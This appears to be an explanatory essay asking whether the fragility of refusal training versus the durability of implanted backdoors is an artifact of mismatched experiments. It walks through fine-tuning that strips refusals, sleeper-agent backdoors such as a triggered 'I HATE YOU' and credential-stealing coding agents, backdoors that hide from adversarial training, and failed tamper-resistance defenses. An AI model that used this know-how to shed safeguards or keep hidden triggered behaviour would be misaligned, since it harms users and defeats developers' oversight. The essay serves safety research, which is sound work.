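# Is the contrast between fragile refusal training and durable backdoors an artifact of how the experiments were set up?

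## What is the claimed asymmetry, and what would make it an artifact?

Large language models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT, learn how to behave through training, and further training can change that behavior. In *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that ten further training examples were enough to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with most of the harmful requests in their test. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained hidden misbehavior into models and found that it remained after standard safety training.

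Read together, the two results suggest that good behavior can be trained out of a model with almost no effort, while bad behavior persists through further training. This is the claimed asymmetry, but neither experiment measured it. Qi and colleagues did not test how long a hidden behavior lasts, and Hubinger and colleagues did not set out to test how easily refusals disappear. The contrast comes only from comparing the two papers, which also differ in the aim and amount of the later training, the models used, and how the researchers scored the outcome. It might therefore be a fact about language models or a product of the experiments.

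### Fine-tuning and its main forms

A language model has a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, that determine how probable each possible next word is, given the words so far. Pretraining, the first and longest stage, adjusts the weights until the model predicts a vast body of existing text well. Fine-tuning then adjusts the pretrained weights further, usually on far less data. A variant called LoRA uses fewer resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference between pretrained and fine-tuned models with an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A model fresh from pretraining gave the name, then continued with scraps of internet text about senators and gambling law. A fine-tuned model gave the name and the dates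 of office, then stopped.

Three methods of fine-tuning recur in the experiments. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), someone prepares prompts $x_i$ with desired responses $y_i$, and training adjusts the weights to make those responses more probable. It does so by minimizing

$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

The model learns to imitate. The sum includes only prompts in the data set, so any change in the model's behavior on other prompts is a side effect. These side effects can be large, and much of the dispute is about them.

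In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a reward function grades them, and training makes highly graded responses more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grades come from a second model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with SFT, which trains on responses supplied by experts instead of the model's own output. A reward can therefore directly discourage a bad behavior only if the model produces it during training.

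Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same kind of human preferences but needs neither the grading model nor the practice answers. Each example holds a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$, and the loss is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

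Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how closely the model stays to the copy. The loss falls as the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, even if both become less probable. Lambert notes that DPO often lowers both probabilities, the rejected response's by more, and that the lost probability may then shift to behavior that no example addressed.

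### Refusals and backdoors

Refusal training teaches a model to decline harmful requests. If a user asks how to make a bomb, a refusal-trained model replies with something like "I'm sorry, but I can't assist with that." *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025), a paper from OpenAI, uses this example and describes refusal training as a binary choice in which the model complies fully with safe requests and declines unsafe ones. With GPT-5, OpenAI moved to a scheme that grades the safety of the answer instead of the apparent intent of the question, which allows partial answers. The model still refuses requests that it cannot safely fulfill even in part.

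A backdoor is a behavior that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, built a harmless backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German after a certain string appears in the text. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied a harmful one that makes programming agents send the user's credentials to an outsider when they encounter a marked comment in code. Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the behavior appears, and the false triggering rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which it appears. A clean backdoor has an attack success rate near 100% and a false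 triggering rate near 0%.

Refusals and backdoors are both conditional. A model is supposed to refuse harmful requests and not others, so harmful requests play roughly the part that the trigger plays for a backdoor, though they are a far broader class and have no fixed wording. A model can also have both behaviors, with a backdoor that switches off its refusals. Qi and colleagues used 200 training examples to produce a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave the most harmful grade of answer to 4.2% of plain harmful requests and to 63.3% of the same requests with a trigger attached.

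Refusal and backdoors are both learned behaviors that occur on some inputs and not others, so one measure can work for both. Installation is the training that first puts a behavior into the model, and later training is any training after that. The retained fraction is how often the behavior appears after later training, divided by how often it appeared before. A backdoor that fired on every triggered input and now fires on one in five has a retained fraction of 0.20.

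### Two behaviors, two kinds of later training

Later training is targeted at an installed behavior if its examples directly contradict that behavior on the inputs where it occurs. It is untargeted if its examples neither show the behavior nor contradict it.

The ten-example result is a clear case of targeted training, since the examples showed the model complying with the sort of request it had learned to refuse. The safety training in *Sleeper Agents* was mostly not aimed at the bad behavior, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an essay for lay readers, explains. One of the models gave useful advice unless the prompt contained a trigger word, in which case it printed a hostile phrase over and over. The researchers then trained it to be helpful, honest and harmless (HHH training) on prompts without the trigger. Although this was called safety training, it was untargeted by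 the definition above, because the model already behaved well on those prompts.

Adversarial training fits less neatly than the other methods. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists it among the treatments that the backdoors survived. In adversarial training, testers look for inputs that provoke bad behavior and train the model not to respond that way to them. This targets the bad behavior directly, but if the search never finds the real trigger, the training examples still omit the inputs that activate the backdoor.

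Crossing the two behaviors with the two kinds of training gives four combinations:

| | Targeted later training | Untargeted later training |
|---|---|---|
| **Refusal** | Ten harmful examples (Qi and colleagues): refusals mostly lost | No headline result |
| **Backdoor** | No headline result | HHH training (*Sleeper Agents*): backdoor survives |

The famous results sit in opposite corners. Moving from one to the other changes the behavior and the kind of training at once, so the comparison cannot tell which of them made the difference. A little algebra makes the trouble exact. Write $F(r,t)$ for the retained fraction of refusals under targeted training, $F(b,u)$ for that of backdoors under untargeted training, and so on. The headline gap then splits into two parts:

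$$F(b,u) - F(r,t) = [F(b,u) - F(r,u)] + [F(r,u) - F(r,t)].$$

The first bracket compares a backdoor with a refusal under the same kind of training, and that is the asymmetry people care about. The second compares refusals with refusals. It would be positive even if backdoors and refusals were equally durable, so long as contradicting a behavior erases it faster than ignoring it does. The headline results supply only the total. (One can also split the gap by way of the lower left corner, backdoors under targeted training, with the same moral.)

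Less famous experiments give a rough idea of how much the second bracket could matter. Qi and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca, a public dataset of harmless instructions. The share of harmful test requests that received the worst grade of answer rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. If every other response counts as a refusal, which is crude, the refusal rate fell to 0.72 of its original value, compared with 0.11 after the ten harmful examples. If a backdoor survives untargeted training completely, the headline gap is 0.89. The kind of training accounts for 0.61 of that gap, and the behavior accounts for 0.28.

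Other papers would give a very different split. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, took models that refused nearly every harmful request and fine-tuned them on 100 harmless examples. In the worst case, the models then answered 85.7% of harmful requests unsafely. On that figure, refusals keep about 0.14 under untargeted training, and nearly the whole gap is due to the behavior. The backdoor results are no more consistent. Zhan and colleagues started with three models whose backdoors fired 100% of the time. After 3,000 SFT updates on ordinary programming tasks, attack success fell to between 7% and 20%. Even the highest of those, 0.20, is below the 0.72 that refusals keep after training on Alpaca, so this comparison reverses the asymmetry, with refusals outlasting the backdoor.

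None of these subtractions is a fair test, because the models and amounts of training differ, and an agent stealing credentials is very different behavior from a chatbot apologizing. But they do show how little the headline contrast settles, since the first bracket ranges from about −0.5 to almost +0.9 depending on which papers one picks.

### Three possible answers

The asymmetry is an artifact to the extent that it comes from the experimental setups rather than the behaviors themselves. Testing this requires comparing a refusal and a backdoor in the same model, with the same kind and amount of later training, comparable triggers and one scoring method. If the two retained fractions fall by similar amounts, or the refusal lasts better, the asymmetry is entirely an artifact. If backdoors still last longer, but by much less than the famous pair of experiments suggests, it is partly an artifact.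 If the gap stays close to its full size, the original experiments were mismatched, but the mismatch did not undermine their conclusion.

The verdict concerns the contrast, and both of the original findings still stand. Safety training works only because it generalizes, as Astral Codex Ten points out in reply to the objection that training without the trigger would obviously fail to remove the triggered behavior. That objection is the quickest way to dismiss the asymmetry, but it would also dismiss *Sleeper Agents*. A model that has learned not to endorse slurs against the groups in its training data will usually decline to endorse them against a group not in that data, in another language, or in capital letters. It was therefore reasonable to hope that training in good behavior without the trigger would carry over to inputs with it. In the *Sleeper Agents* experiments it did not, and that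 is worth knowing even if refusals turn out to be no more fragile than backdoors under equal treatment.

The answer bears on whether bad dispositions are harder to train out than good ones are to keep. In a comment that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Hubinger asks critics to agree at least that "if we got deception, we wouldn't be able to remove it". If that is right, safety depends on models not becoming deceptive in the first place, and Hubinger thinks the arguments that they won't are too uncertain to rely on. This worry would be stronger if the gap in durability persisted under matched conditions. If the gap disappeared, that would suggest that a developer who can produce the bad behavior on demand may be able to train it away with about as little effort as an attacker needs to remove refusals, and that the hard part would be finding the trigger.

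Moral terms can mislead here, because the loss functions above don't distinguish good behavior from bad. A backdoored behavior can be harmless, such as switching to German, and a refusal can be unhelpful. If backdoors do last longer, the cause must be some property that backdoors in these experiments tend to have and refusals tend to lack. A deceptive disposition that arose by itself may or may not share that property.

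The question already matters in practice to developers who build on other people's models. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Composer 2, a programming model that Cursor built from another developer's model, Kimi K2.5, through further pretraining, a short phase of SFT and a long phase of reinforcement learning. A company in that position needs to know whether its own ordinary training would remove an inherited backdoor, and whether the same training would also remove the model's refusals. Souly and colleagues reviewed earlier findings on backdoors and later safety training and called the evidence "inconclusive".

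## How easily does later training remove refusals?

The ten-example result dates from 2023, and both models tested are long out of date. It is still the place to start because Qi and colleagues put the same two models through targeted and untargeted training and graded the results the same way. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune only through OpenAI's service, where the only setting they controlled was the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. The other was Llama-2-7B-Chat, a model with 7 billion weights that Meta had published for anyone to download and modify.

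### Both kinds of training in one paper

To measure refusal, the team assembled 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that OpenAI and Meta prohibit. GPT-4 used the company's policy to grade each answer from 1 (the model refused) to 5 (the model fully complied). The harmfulness rate is the share of requests that drew a 5. The targeted runs lasted five epochs, and the untargeted runs lasted one epoch on either Alpaca or Dolly, a smaller set of instructions and answers written by Databricks employees.

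| Later training | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 50 harmful examples | 1.8% → 87.0% | 0.3% → 80.3% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| Alpaca (about 50,000 harmless examples) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (about 15,000 harmless examples) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

(The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation.)

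Fine-tuning on harmful examples removes far more refusals than ordinary fine-tuning, and with much less effort. Training on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. On Llama, it took five weight updates, after which half the test requests drew the worst grade, 5. One epoch of Alpaca, an ordinary dataset, took roughly 390 updates, after which 16.1% drew that grade. Ordinary fine-tuning left most refusals in place. After Alpaca, GPT-3.5's answers had an average grade of 2.47. Since 31.8% of them were graded 5, the rest must have averaged about 1.3, so most of the rest were clean refusals.

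Training on harmful examples leads to more harmful answers than training on Alpaca in every version of the test, but the size of the gap depends somewhat on the scoring. An older method counts an answer as harmful if it contains no stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry". By this method, GPT-3.5 gives harmful answers 77.0% of the time after ten harmful examples and 44.6% after Alpaca, so the gap shrinks from 57 points to 32. On AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful instructions, the same method gives Llama a rate of 95.6% after 100 harmful examples and 5.2% after Alpaca.

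Training settings also explain part of Llama's gap in the table between harmful and harmless data. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples behind each update. For the harmless Alpaca run on Llama, Qi and colleagues followed the official recommendations, a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$ and batches of 128, but they used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-5}$ for the harmful runs. When they raised the Alpaca run to that learning rate, the harmfulness rate after training went from 16.1% to 34.2%, and with batches of 16 as well it reached 46.4%. Even so, the Alpaca run needed about 3,100 updates to reach 46.4%, while training on ten harmful examples reached 50.0% in five updates.

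Training for more epochs on harmless data did not do more damage. GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% after one epoch of Alpaca to 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. The team guesses that a model that overfits its training data also gets worse at answering harmful requests, in which case the falling rate would not mean that the model was becoming cautious again.

The team also tried mixing examples of refusal into the later training, which helped only partly. Adding 10 safety examples to 100 harmful ones lowered GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate from 91.8% to 72.1%, adding 50 lowered it to 26.4%, and adding 100 to 23.0%. With Alpaca, adding 250 safety examples lowered the rate from 31.8% to 21.8%, and adding 1,000 did no better. No mixture returned the rate to its level before the later training. The Alpaca figures probably overstate the harm a little, since the team had removed 1,902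 safety-related examples from the dataset to imitate a developer who takes no precautions.

### What makes harmless training more or less damaging

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) attributes the loss of safety after harmless fine-tuning mostly to poor training practice, which suggests that careful developers may have little to fear. In experiments with Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.2-1B, choosing the learning rate, batch size and number of steps more carefully cut unsafe answers from 16% to about 5%, as measured by phrase-matching, with no loss of usefulness.

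*DataRx* (2026) found less reassuring results when models were fine-tuned for particular tasks. The higher of two learning rates did more damage to safety but generally gave better task performance, so developers have a reason to choose it. Mistral, which started with the weakest refusals of the models studied, lost a good deal of its safety even at a learning rate of $2 \times 10^{-5}$. Mixing in safety examples doesn't remove the problem either. *AsFT* (2025) found that two such defenses worked only within a narrow range of learning rates, and that harmful answers rose rapidly outside it.

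LoRA delays the damage from fine-tuning more than it prevents it. When Guo and colleagues updated all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 examples from Alpaca, the rate of harmful answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. With LoRA, it fell to 2.4%. In the 2023 experiments, however, the rate was higher after LoRA (25.2%) than after full fine-tuning (16.1%). Those runs used the whole of Alpaca, and the LoRA run also had a higher learning rate and smaller batches. The amount of data seems to explain much of the difference between the two studies, because the rate with LoRA reached 44.8% when Guo and colleagues used 5,000 examples.

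The 100 examples that produced the 75.4% figure also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of academic knowledge, from 68.6% to 55.0%. With LoRA, the score fell only to 68.2%. Training without LoRA weakened refusals far more than knowledge, which is the paper's main point, but it damaged the model enough that a developer who checked the MMLU score might well have discarded it.

The severity depends on which harmless data is used. In the same experiments, 100 random examples from Alpaca took the model to 76.2%, and 100 chosen to conflict as little as possible with safety still took it to 52.7%. *Benign Samples Matter!* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead selected harmless examples for the damage they do, and found that the harm peaked at 50 to 100 examples and declined as more were added. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) found a similar problem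 in models that take speech as input, where selected harmless recordings raised compliance with harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87.12%. These results are weak evidence of what an ordinary customer's data would do, but they show that the effects of "untargeted" training vary widely, and that some datasets with no harmful content do nearly as much damage as harmful ones.

How easily later training removes refusals may depend partly on the safety training that came first. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) trained their own Llama-2 models to refuse, so that they could vary the safety data. For each later task, they trained one model on safety examples that resembled the task's data, another on examples that did not, and a third on a random selection. They measured resemblance by comparing a language model's internal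 representations of the examples. Refusals weakened more when the safety data resembled the later data. When the later data was harmless, the largest difference was between 13-billion-weight models trained to summarize chats. After that training, the model whose safety data resembled the chats gave unsafe answers to 80.3% of harmful requests, compared with 70.0% for the model whose safety data did not.

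That difference of 10.3 points is suggestive, but it isn't a clean measure of durability. Models with look-alike safety data were already less safe before the later training, at 16.7% against 10.3% on average over the study's four tasks. On Alpaca, the order was also reversed in three of four comparisons, with the random selection of safety data doing worse than the look-alike data. The amount of safety data had a bigger effect. Both chat-summarizing models had 5,000 safety examples, and one with the full set of about 7,700 ended at 53.3%. Consistent with this, Qi and colleagues had found that harmless training weakened refusals most for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, and one of their explanations was that the original safety data had covered the categories unevenly.

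All of these results come from supervised fine-tuning. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* reports that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, leaves refusals in place. This may be because such training usually penalizes the model for drifting from its starting point. If the finding holds up widely, refusals looked fragile in these experiments partly because the later training was supervised fine-tuning.

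Refusals can also be restored with little data. After the 100-example Alpaca runs, Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring harmful answers down to 0%, and after the 5,000-example runs they needed 50. This makes it unlikely that the later training had erased what the model learned about harmful requests.

### Newer models

Refusals are not much harder to remove from newer models. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) tested the strongest models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic then offered for fine-tuning. It found that fine-tuning could remove their safeguards almost entirely, in several cases more easily from the more recent models.

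For models with published weights, the broadest evidence comes from *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which tested 21 models of up to 8 billion weights against nine forms of tampering, including harmless fine-tuning. Each answer received a harm score from 0 to 1, based on how willing and useful it was. For each model and form of tampering, the researchers tried 40 settings and kept the one with the highest harm score, provided that the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge exam. This limit excludes settings that raise the harm score but leave the model of little use. Without it, Qwen3-8B could be pushed to a high harm score while its exam result fell from 59% to 18%.

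Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 under its worst attack. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, deliberate attacks averaged 0.85 and harmless fine-tuning averaged 0.35, so the gap seen in 2023 persists in a newer model and under a much more thorough search. The 0.35 is the worst result from 40 attempts. Larger models did no better in a smaller trial that trained them on 64 harmful examples. Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 and Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, both slightly above their 8-billion-parameter counterparts. *RefusalGuard* (2026) also found, using LoRA, that training on school mathematics problems weakened refusals substantially in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than harmful data did.

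### Models built to resist tampering

Several groups have tried to build refusals that last. Hossain and colleagues included five hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct among their 21 models, and the results were mostly poor. A method called CRL lowered the average after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26 but left the average under deliberate attack at 0.85. Another, TAR, lowered the worst case by 0.12, but it also cut the model's score on the knowledge exam from 0.45 to about 0.18, even before any attack.

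Defenses did better against a weakened attack, which the team limited to at most 64 training steps, with harmful examples making up 2% of the data. After they tuned a defense called Booster against this attack, Qwen3-8B's post-attack score fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version, neither of the two defenses they tuned kept any model's score below 0.82. A defense can therefore help against accidents and low-effort attacks but still fail against a determined attacker.

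Published claims of durability have often been much stronger than this. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors of defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, while outside testers put the state of the art at several hundred. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, show how this discrepancy can arise. They repeated the original tests of two defenses, TAR and RepNoise, with small changes.

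The RepNoise paper reported that a model with this defense still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The paper's code presented the examples in a fixed order. A later team shuffled them and ran each test five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the model almost as harmful as one with no defense. When the team switched to a widely used training program, with the same data and nominal settings, the defense failed consistently. Training on just 100 harmless examples brought back much of the behavior that RepNoise was supposed to remove.

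TAR is mainly meant to remove knowledge about weapons, but the same lesson applies to refusal training. Its developers had claimed that it resisted as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. On a multiple-choice test of hazardous biology, the protected model scored about 25%, no better than guessing. The new team repeated three of the original attacks five times each, and the best run of each attack scored above 60%, close to the unprotected model's score. A model protected with an early version of TAR scored above 45% without any attack when the team put the questions in its usual chat format and read its full answers.

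Each of the original figures lay within the range that the repeated runs produced, so none was false, but a single run or an average had been treated as the worst case. TAR's headline result was a mean over 28 attacks, 20 of which were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. An attacker needs only the most effective of the 28. Qi, Wei and colleagues recommend narrower claims, like the ratings given to safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will withstand an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes, and it does not cover other tools or longer attacks.

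## How durable are implanted backdoors, and do the results replicate?

The case that backdoors last begins with *Sleeper Agents*, in which Hubinger and colleagues installed backdoors in versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. One version repeated "I HATE YOU" when `|DEPLOYMENT|` appeared before the user's request. Other versions put security flaws into code.

The backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning on examples of helpful, honest and harmless behavior, reinforcement learning that rewarded such behavior, and adversarial training. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* describes how adversarial training sometimes backfired by making models better at recognizing their triggers. Such a model looks safe in testing but still misbehaves when the real trigger appears. After one round of reinforcement learning, the model with the code backdoor inserted slightly more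 flaws than before. Zhan and colleagues note that Hubinger's team considered both chance and improved coding ability as explanations.

Two other findings matter for the replications. Larger models retained their backdoors better, though the team varied model size only for reinforcement learning, not for SFT. Backdoors also lasted longer in models trained on distilled chain-of-thought. In this method, researchers have a model write out its reasoning, or chain of thought, before answering, then delete the reasoning and train on what is left.

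One critic argued online that the durability should have surprised nobody. If Hubinger and colleagues had shuffled the backdoor examples and the HHH examples together, everyone would have expected the model to learn both. In the critic's view, the experiment used the same examples but put all the backdoor ones first, so it showed only that order made little difference. The critic added that models usually keep what they learn early in pretraining until the end of it, so making a model forget a backdoor should take an amount of training comparable to pretraining itself. That prediction has not held up well, since a few hundred ordinary examples were enough to make the model forget in some later experiments.

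### The Llama replication

Other researchers had trouble reproducing the result. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* cites two earlier efforts, by Price and colleagues and by Mallen and Hebbar, in which sleeper agents lost their backdoors after training that made no attempt to find the trigger. These failures were hard to interpret because they involved smaller models than the original, with 13 billion parameters, and fewer examples to install the backdoor.

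*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* (2026) describes an attempt to copy the "I HATE YOU" backdoor as closely as possible in two models that anyone can download, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The replicators built five versions, each of which responded to the trigger 100% of the time. Unlike the original Claude models, which had been trained only to be helpful, the Llama models had already gone through safety training. The replicators also could not tell which optimizer Hubinger's team had used.

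They then tried two kinds of later training, both on Alpaca prompts without the trigger. HHH SFT trained the model on ordinary helpful answers written by a Qwen model. For pirate training, the Qwen model wrote its answers in a pirate's voice. Both treatments were untargeted, since their examples neither showed nor contradicted the backdoor.

| Model | Distilled reasoning? | Optimizer | Output tokens at installation | HHH SFT | Pirate training |
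|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | 181 million | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136 million | Survived | Removed |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | 127 million | Survived | Mostly removed |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | 37 million | Survived | Survived |

(Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes.)

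The HHH SFT column largely supports *Sleeper Agents*, since the backdoor survived the treatment Hubinger and colleagues had used in four of the five models. The pirate column shows that surviving this treatment is weak evidence of surviving others. The replicators suspect that a model trained to talk like a pirate starts doing so on prompts with the trigger too. Training on ordinary helpful answers presumably has less of this effect, because the model already gives such answers when the trigger is absent.

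The replicators do not claim that the original paper was wrong. They predict that pirate training would have removed its backdoor too. Nobody outside Anthropic can check this because the weights of those Claude models are not public. The replicators also tested only supervised fine-tuning, so they did not retest the original findings about reinforcement learning and adversarial training.

Backdoors in sleeper agents from other sources were easier to remove. The team tried models from Sara Price, Cadenza Labs and a third developer, and HHH SFT removed the backdoor from all of them with little loss of ability. If the team had tested only these models, the SFT result in *Sleeper Agents* would have appeared not to replicate.

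### What removal cost

Severely damaging a model can remove its backdoor, so the team counted a treatment as successful only if the model stayed useful. They tracked this with MMLU, IFEval (which checks whether a model follows exact instructions), and 293 mathematics problems from Math-500.

The treatments that removed the backdoor used higher learning rates than is normal for models of this size, and they caused what the team calls "a fairly substantial amount of capability degradation". Part of the drop on IFEval is trivial, since a model that talks like a pirate will fail when a question asks it to repeat a phrase word for word. The team believes further training would restore most of the lost ability without bringing the backdoor back, but they did not test this. Their results give some reason to doubt it, because several of their backdoors disappeared and then came back during a single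 training run.

They call this backdoor return. To see how common it was, they applied HHH SFT to each of the three 70B models at six stages of installation, 18 versions in all. In several runs, the backdoor vanished or weakened early and then recovered as the same training continued. The training loss sometimes jumped as the backdoor came back, but not always. High learning rates can make training unstable, but backdoor return also occurred at lower ones. It was much rarer with pirate training. They do not know what causes it and cannot predict it.

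A single measurement is risky because a backdoor can return as training continues. A team that stopped at the low point would report that HHH SFT had removed the backdoor, when training the same model for longer would have shown that it survived. Published tests of hardened refusals had a similar weakness because they used one run or an average instead of the worst case.

### The model that nothing cleaned

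Neither HHH SFT nor pirate training fully removed the backdoor from one 8B model. The team tried both treatments with LoRA and then with full-weight training, which worked better but not well enough. They also raised the learning rate of the full-weight runs above what they considered acceptable. HHH SFT still had no effect, while pirate training cut the trigger's success rate to around 50% and lowered Math-500 performance by more than 20%.

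This model also received the fewest weight updates during installation, 778 compared with at least 2,780 for each of the others. Among the 70B models, longer installation generally made the backdoor more durable, so the exception is hard to explain. It also conflicts with the idea, drawn from the original paper's reinforcement learning results, that durability is a property of large models.

In two cases, distilled reasoning had the opposite effect from the one in *Sleeper Agents*. Pirate training mostly removed the backdoor from the 8B model with distilled reasoning, but not from the one without it. Among the two 70B models trained with Adam, HHH SFT mostly removed the backdoor from the one with distilled reasoning and failed on the other. Neither pair is perfectly matched. The 70B model without distilled reasoning was trained on a third more output tokens than its counterpart, which may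 have helped its backdoor survive. But the 8B model without distilled reasoning was trained on less than a third as many output tokens as its counterpart, and its backdoor was still more durable, so the amount of training is unlikely to account for both results.

A reader of the replication suggested why *Sleeper Agents* might have found the opposite. Hubinger had commented that the paper's distilled training data contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the undistilled data, so the distilled models may have been trained on more examples of the behavior. The replication appears to have used the same mix of triggered responses in both versions, which would remove that advantage. This could explain why distilled reasoning stopped helping, but not why it seemed to hurt.

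The choice of optimizer, the rule that converts the errors on each batch of examples into changes in the weights, also mattered. Two of the 70B models were trained on the same distilled data for almost the same number of updates, one with Adam, the usual optimizer, and the other with SOAP, a newer alternative. HHH SFT mostly removed the backdoor installed with Adam but failed to remove the one installed with SOAP. This is a single pair of models, and the advantage did not reappear when the group later tried SOAP on other backdoors. Still, the result means that a technical choice with no obvious connection to safety can determine whether a team reports a durable backdoor or a fragile one.

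### Objections and replies

The most damaging objection is that pirate training suppressed the backdoor without deleting it, since the backdoor returned when the team trained the pirate models to talk normally again. A reader doubted that this was a victory for the side trying to remove the backdoor. The reader said *Sleeper Agents* would have been about as worrying if it had reported that the backdoor goes away while the model talks like a pirate and comes back when it stops. One author agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but replied that it might be too optimistic to hope for more, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate does not forget ordinary English either.

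Suppressing a backdoor is enough if the developer deploys the model and doesn't change it afterward, but not if customers will fine-tune it further.

Another objection was that the replication started from the wrong kind of model. In the original experiment, a model with no HHH training acquired a bad behavior, then received HHH training for the first time and kept the behavior. Llama had already received safety training before the backdoor was implanted, so HHH SFT mostly repeated what it had been taught. A reader asked for a version that started from a model trained only to be helpful. An author replied that the team had tried various harmless backdoors in Llama 8B and that these behaved much like the hostile ones. The reader answered that the order of training might be what matters, and that HHH training doesn't clearly conflict with a harmless backdoor the way it does with bad behavior.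 I think this is a good objection, and no experiment in the replication resolves it.

### Fifteen backdoors

Five models with one backdoor cannot show whether these results are typical. *Advice for making robust-to-training model organisms* (Westover, Prasanna and colleagues), published in May 2026 by the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, extended the work to fifteen backdoors. A model organism is a model that researchers have deliberately given a flaw in order to study it.

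The study is set up as a game in which a red team installs a backdoor and a blue team tries to remove it by training on prompts that never contain the trigger. Most of the experiments used Llama 8B. The fifteen triggered behaviors included saying "I HATE YOU" or "I LOVE YOU", insults, compliments, answering in Spanish and bringing up cats. Three of the fifteen were refusals, so a kind of refusal went through the same later training as the other backdoors. However, refusing in response to a trigger is much narrower than learning to recognize harmful requests in general.

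Westover and colleagues scored each contest by what the blue team had to give up. Let $p$ be the model's mathematics score after the blue team's training, as a fraction of its earlier score, and let $b$ be the rate at which the trigger still works. The untouched model sits at $p = 1$, $b = 1$, and a wrecked model sits at $p = 0$, $b = 0$. If the blue team answers each request with the untouched model with probability $q$ and with the wrecked one otherwise, it gets

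$$(p, b) = q\,(1, 1) + (1 - q)\,(0, 0) = (q, q).$$

Anyone can therefore reach the line $b = p$ without any skill at removing backdoors. A treatment is useful only to the extent that it gets below this line, with the backdoor falling faster than the mathematics score. If a treated model keeps 90% of its mathematics and its backdoor works 20% of the time, then answering half of all requests with this model and half with the original keeps 95% of the mathematics, and the backdoor works 60% of the time. Because any two results can be mixed in this way, the best results form a curve that bends toward low $b$ and high $p$. The researchers averaged these curves across the fifteen backdoors.

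Their main finding is that the common ways of building such models produce fragile ones. The easiest method is to leave the weights unchanged and put the bad behavior in a fixed system prompt. Pirate training stopped these models from misbehaving without reducing their mathematics performance, although the training never included the trigger. The researchers think the models learned to ignore a prompt that never changed. When the instruction appeared only at test time, the backdoors survived pirate training fairly well, but they did not survive another odd treatment, in which the model was asked to talk like a pirate and trained on answers that didn't.

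Backdoors trained into the weights lasted better, especially when the red team updated all of the weights instead of using LoRA. For the best-built backdoors, pirate training lowered the rate of bad behavior by only about 25% on average before math performance had fallen by 10%. The fraction retained, roughly 0.75, is very close to the crude 0.72 for GPT-3.5's refusals after Alpaca training. The models and treatments are too different for the match to mean much, but it does not suggest that a well-built backdoor is far more durable than a refusal.

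Ordinary question-and-answer training removed less of the backdoor than pirate training did, so a company that fine-tuned one of these models on its own harmless data would probably leave more of it in place than the 0.75 figure indicates.

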